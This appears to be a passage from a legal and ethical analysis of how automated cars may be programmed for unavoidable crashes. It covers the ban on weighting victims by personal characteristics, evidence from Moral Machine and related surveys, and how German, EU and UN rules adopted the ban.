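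The precedent Kirchmair cites is also weak. *Finogenov*, the European Court of Human Rights' judgment on the Moscow theatre siege, concerned force against hostage-takers. Article 2 permits absolutely necessary force to defend against unlawful violence, to make an arrest or prevent an escape, and to put down a riot. He concedes that none of these exceptions covers a car accident and that probably only a ruling by the court will settle the question.

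Until then the argument is most useful outside Germany, where no clause like Article 1(1) of the Basic Law blocks it. But lawyers disagree even in Austria, whose constitution has no general dignity clause. Iris Eisenberger relied on Article 2 itself to argue that nobody may program an algorithm to kill the smallest number of people, and others have contradicted her.

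## A child or an older person: the ban on personal characteristics and its path into law

Suppose an automated car comes over a crest and there is a child in the left half of its lane and an older person in the right half. The car cannot stop in time, and it will hit one of them whichever way it steers. Counting victims cannot settle this case, because there is one person on each side.

Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist and member of the commission, discussed such a case in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with his university, TUM in Munich. He said a car should not decide by age, physical condition or sex. He argued that because human dignity is inviolable, nobody may program a car along the lines of "If in doubt, hit the man with the walking frame". When the interviewer objected that most drivers would probably do just that, Lütge drew the distinction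 behind Rule 8 between a driver's choice in the moment and a program written for future cases.

The ban requires the programmer to leave out personal characteristics, but the car still hits somebody. Lütge, discussing a child on a cliff road, said the only option was to brake as effectively as possible. On the crest, the software could also use facts about the situation, such as which path leaves more room to brake. If the paths are equally good, a random choice seems acceptable. Joerden rejected random choice in his garage example because only one option there was lawful, but here neither person has a better claim than the other.

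### Equal worth and lost years

If every life has equal worth, no fact about the child or the older person can justify hitting one rather than the other. The Federal Constitutional Court protected airline passengers who might have had only minutes to live, so an older pedestrian with ten or fifteen years left has at least as strong a claim to protection.

Many people will object that the child loses far more, because an eight-year-old might have 75 years left and a 75-year-old might have 12. Health economists often measure harm in years of healthy life lost, and by that measure the child's death is a much greater harm.

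This reasoning is hard to confine to the case it was meant for. Six 75-year-olds have 72 years left between them, so a program that counts remaining years would run over all six to spare one eight-year-old. It would also favour healthy people over the chronically ill, and women over men, because women live longer on average. The program would therefore distinguish between victims by gender and constitution, the other characteristics on Rule 9's list.

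A better version of the objection applies only to age. Everyone who is old was once young, so a rule that spares the young could treat people equally over their whole lives, giving each person more protection in childhood and less in old age. Health economists call this the "fair innings" argument. It resembles the commission's own view that harm minimisation may be in everyone's interest before anyone knows who the victims will be.

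But people know their age when the software goes on sale. Someone who is 75 then gets only the added risk, because no such car protected them as a child. The program therefore fails the equal-risk condition for about a lifetime after its introduction. After that, the main argument against it is that a person's right to life does not diminish with age. That argument is sufficient under German constitutional law, though it will not persuade everyone who finds the fair innings argument attractive.

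### What people chose in experiments

Most people who played the Moral Machine, an online game about unavoidable accidents, would have spared the child rather than the older person. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each session, players saw 13 accidents. For each one, they were shown what would happen if the car stayed on course or swerved, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. The accidents varied in nine respects, including the number of characters and their age, gender, fitness and social status.

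Several features varied at once, so the researchers used conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each feature changes people's choices when averaged over the others. The probability of sparing younger characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones. Since players always spared one side, they spared the younger characters roughly 75% of the time and the older ones 25%. Only the preferences for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer were comparably strong. Players also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly.

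Awad and colleagues compared these results with Rule 9. They wrote that the rule leaves open whether cars may sacrifice a few people to save many, and that the public would strongly support such programming. They left out the rule's ban on offsetting victims, so their account makes Rule 9 look more permissive than it is. They found that the rule's treatment of age "clearly clashes" with public preferences. They warned of a strong backlash when an automated car sacrifices a child, but did not conclude that lawmakers should follow the public.

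The players had chosen to take part, so they were not a representative sample of any country's population. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a group that included much of Latin America.

A year earlier, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had 189 people drive a car in virtual reality and choose which of two lanes to take, and so whom to hit. When one adult stood in one lane and two in the other, only 7 of the 189 hit the two. Most participants would also drive onto the pavement and hit one adult to spare a larger group on the road.

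In pairings of a child, an adult and an old man, participants mostly spared the younger person. Children are also shorter, so the researchers added a kneeling adult as a check. Most participants still spared the child, which suggests that height was not the main reason.

The researchers thought participants might have been weighing years of healthy life. But participants might also have thought a child more likely to die in a collision, the researchers noted, and some said afterwards that the car had been too slow to kill anyone. The study therefore cannot show whether people were counting lost years or protecting whoever looked most fragile. It also recorded what people did as drivers, and Lütge replied that a programmer is in a different position.

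Players of the Moral Machine had no option to say that a car should ignore age. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that this had produced the apparent preference for unequal treatment. They surveyed roughly representative samples of 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in Britain. About half had to choose which group a car should save, while the others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

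People who had to choose whom to save answered much like the players of the Moral Machine, and 87.7% saved women over men. When people could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% chose it for men and women, and about 80% for children and elderly people.

In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's article, the Moral Machine team objected to the wording of the answer options. The options that favoured one group mentioned killing the other, but the equal option did not mention killing. The team argued that it could just as well have described a car that would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tested a more neutral wording on 843 Americans. In that version, the car decided whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. According to the reply, support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions,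 but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender and 88.8% wanted them to ignore fitness.

The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from sliders that players could move after their 13 decisions. Each of the nine factors had a slider, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 players who used the sliders, equality was the most common answer for gender and fitness, but most still favoured the young. Each slider started at an estimate based on the player's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answers, although more than 99% of those who saw the sliders moved at least one.

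When asked directly, most people in these studies agreed with Rule 9 on gender and fitness. The result for age depended on the method. Researchers have since reused the nine factors to test language models, as in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), but a model's answers are not evidence of what the public wants.

### A majority against a constitutional right

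Even a clear majority in favor would not make it lawful in Germany to program cars to spare children over older people. Constitutional rights exist partly to protect people whom a majority would put at a disadvantage, and parliament cannot remove the guarantee of human dignity by amending the constitution. One expert said in *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?*, the Science Media Center's collection of reactions to the Moral Machine, that the Basic Law already rules out discriminatory legislation on dilemma situations.

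Bigman and Gray made the same point with a thought experiment, without relying on law. If the Moral Machine had forced players to choose between black and white people, the results might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not mean people want racist cars on their roads. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that preferences are facts about what people want, and that adding them up does not show what is right. Awad might not disagree, since he described the project's original purpose as purely descriptive, according to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022).

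Surveys can still show which rules a government will have to explain, and whether people will accept cars that follow them. They matter more where the constitution leaves lawmakers a choice. Lawmakers arguably have that choice, at least outside Germany, when deciding whether a car may take the number of potential victims into account.

### What became law

The ban on personal characteristics became German law in July 2021, in § 1e(2) no. 2 of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909). The provision covers vehicles that operate without a driver in approved areas. Their accident-avoidance system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm, and must give human life the highest priority. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not apply any "further weighting" by personal characteristics. The manufacturer must declare that the vehicle meets these requirements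 before the Federal Motor Transport Authority grants a permit.

A decree of June 2022 added that if a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering people outside, it may not rank those people's protection below that of the occupants. Kirchmair traces this rule to a Mercedes representative's announcement that the company's cars would put their occupants first.

Six weeks later the EU adopted similar rules for approving fully automated vehicles, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. The relevant points are in Annex II.

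| Rule 9 (2017) | German act (2021) and decree (2022) | EU regulation (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| No distinction by personal characteristics | Adopted for risks to life: § 1e(2) no. 2(c) | Adopted for risks to life: 2.1.1.1 |
| No offsetting of victims | Not adopted | Not adopted |
| Programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | System must be designed to avoid and reduce harm: § 1e(2) no. 2(a) | System must minimise risks to occupants and other road users: 2.1.1 |
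| No sacrifice of non-involved parties | Outsiders may not rank below occupants: decree | Outsiders may not rank below occupants: 2.1.1.2 |
| No rule on vulnerability | No rule in these provisions | Vulnerability should be taken into account: 2.1.2 |

Both laws drop the list of age, gender and constitution and refer only to personal characteristics, so they probably also cover race and social status. Unlike Rule 9, however, they apply only when lives are at risk, so their wording would not cover a car that has to break either a child's leg or an older person's leg.

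Harm minimisation has thus gone from a cautious permission to a requirement, while the ban on offsetting has dropped out.

Kirchmair criticises the laws for not addressing offsetting, because this leaves the decision to manufacturers. One company could program its cars to hit the smaller group, another could program them to stay in their lane, and both could claim to comply. He notes that the EU's duty to minimise risks could support either program. He is right about the wording, although in Germany the constitution and criminal law still apply where the act does not address the question. But lawyers disagree about what these require, so they give engineers little practical guidance. Lütge had wanted a neutral body to keep a catalogue of scenarios with accepted standards and to test cars against it before they went on sale. This would address much of Kirchmair's criticism.

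The EU ban is still in force. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* changed several definitions and test rules and added an annex on automated valet parking, but it did not change Annex II. It was also a step towards approving valet-parking systems in unlimited numbers, whereas the earlier scheme let manufacturers register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year. The new annex limits these systems to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid all collisions with anyone crossing their path, which is close to the aim of Rule 5.

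In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must run audited safety management systems, record data, monitor their cars in traffic, and match or exceed the driving of a competent human. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary on the January draft by the law firm Sidley, reports that systems should reduce the severity of unavoidable collisions. Neither account mentions a ban on weighing people by personal characteristics, but summaries could easily omit a single clause.

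The UN rules also work differently from Rule 9. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), they rely more on safety management and on monitoring cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer could meet such requirements with very different programs for dilemma situations.

### Vulnerability without age

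Under EU law, cars must ignore personal characteristics but should also take account of how vulnerable road users are. That vulnerability depends partly on age and physical constitution.

A formula from Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, helps to show where the conflict arises. For each path *X* open to it, a car could calculate

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x|X)

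Here *s(x)* is the severity of a possible outcome *x*, and *P(x|X)* is the probability of that outcome if the car takes the path. The car adds up the results for all possible outcomes and chooses the path with the lowest total.

Age can decide who is hit even when a car is programmed to minimise harm, whether harm is measured in deaths or in years of life lost. Suppose the car must hit either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old at the same speed, and the risk of death is 10% for the younger person and 30% for the older. A program that minimises expected deaths steers at the 20-year-old. If the two have 60 and 15 years left to live, the expected loss is 6 years for the younger person and 4.5 for the older, so a program that minimises lost years steers at the 70-year-old.

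The program that counts lost years clearly breaks the ban, because it treats one death as worse than the other. A manufacturer could defend the program that counts deaths on the grounds that it gives both lives the same weight and uses age only to predict who will survive. That defence has some support in the word "weighting" in the EU text, but very little in Rule 9, whose English version forbids "any distinction". It would also permit too much, because the car would have to steer at men if women were more likely than men to die in the same collision. The better reading is that the ban also covers predictions, so the car may not use age to estimate anyone's chance of survival in a dilemma situation.

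Anyone who defends the ban has to accept that it can lead to more deaths. If the car ignores age and chooses at random between the two people, it causes an average of 0.2 deaths per crash instead of 0.1, or one extra death in every ten such crashes.

The ban still allows a car to take vulnerability into account before an accident becomes unavoidable, for example by slowing down for a child at the kerb. Point 2.1.2 applies to avoiding collisions as well as mitigating them, so much of its effect can come at this earlier stage. Once an accident is unavoidable, the ban should prevail, because the regulation uses "shall" for the ban and only "should" for vulnerability.

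The car can still use the type of road user. Annex II gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users. They are vulnerable because they have no steel body or airbags around them. The same person may be a pedestrian in the morning and a motorist in the afternoon. Software can therefore use one average figure for all pedestrians and assume that an impact is more dangerous for them than for someone in a car, without estimating anyone's age or constitution.

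The ban is harder to apply to wheelchair users. Annex II lists them separately from pedestrians among the road users that a car must detect, and most people who use a wheelchair do so because of their physical constitution. If the software gave them their own risk figure, it would in effect be distinguishing by constitution. It could avoid this by recognising wheelchairs in normal driving, where they affect how a person moves, and using the pedestrian risk figure when a collision is unavoidable.

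A cyclist with a helmet is more likely to survive a crash than one without, so a car programmed to minimise deaths would steer towards the cyclist with the helmet if it had to hit one of them. The ban does not obviously prevent this, because a helmet is not a personal characteristic, even though people would be penalised for taking care.

Road-user type also affects what a car perceives. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of software that assigns an object a 60% probability of being street and a 40% probability of being a dog. Standard software would treat it as street because that is more likely. But if overlooking a dog is twice as bad as a false alarm, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for assuming street and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for assuming a dog, so the car should assume a dog. Engineers can set a high penalty for overlooking any human being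 without using information about age.

The ban protects people equally only if the software recognises them equally well. If it misses children or wheelchair users more often than other people, they run a higher risk even though nobody programmed the car to distinguish by age or constitution. An approval authority could look for such differences by repeating a test with dummies of different sizes, some in wheelchairs, and comparing when the car brakes and where it steers.
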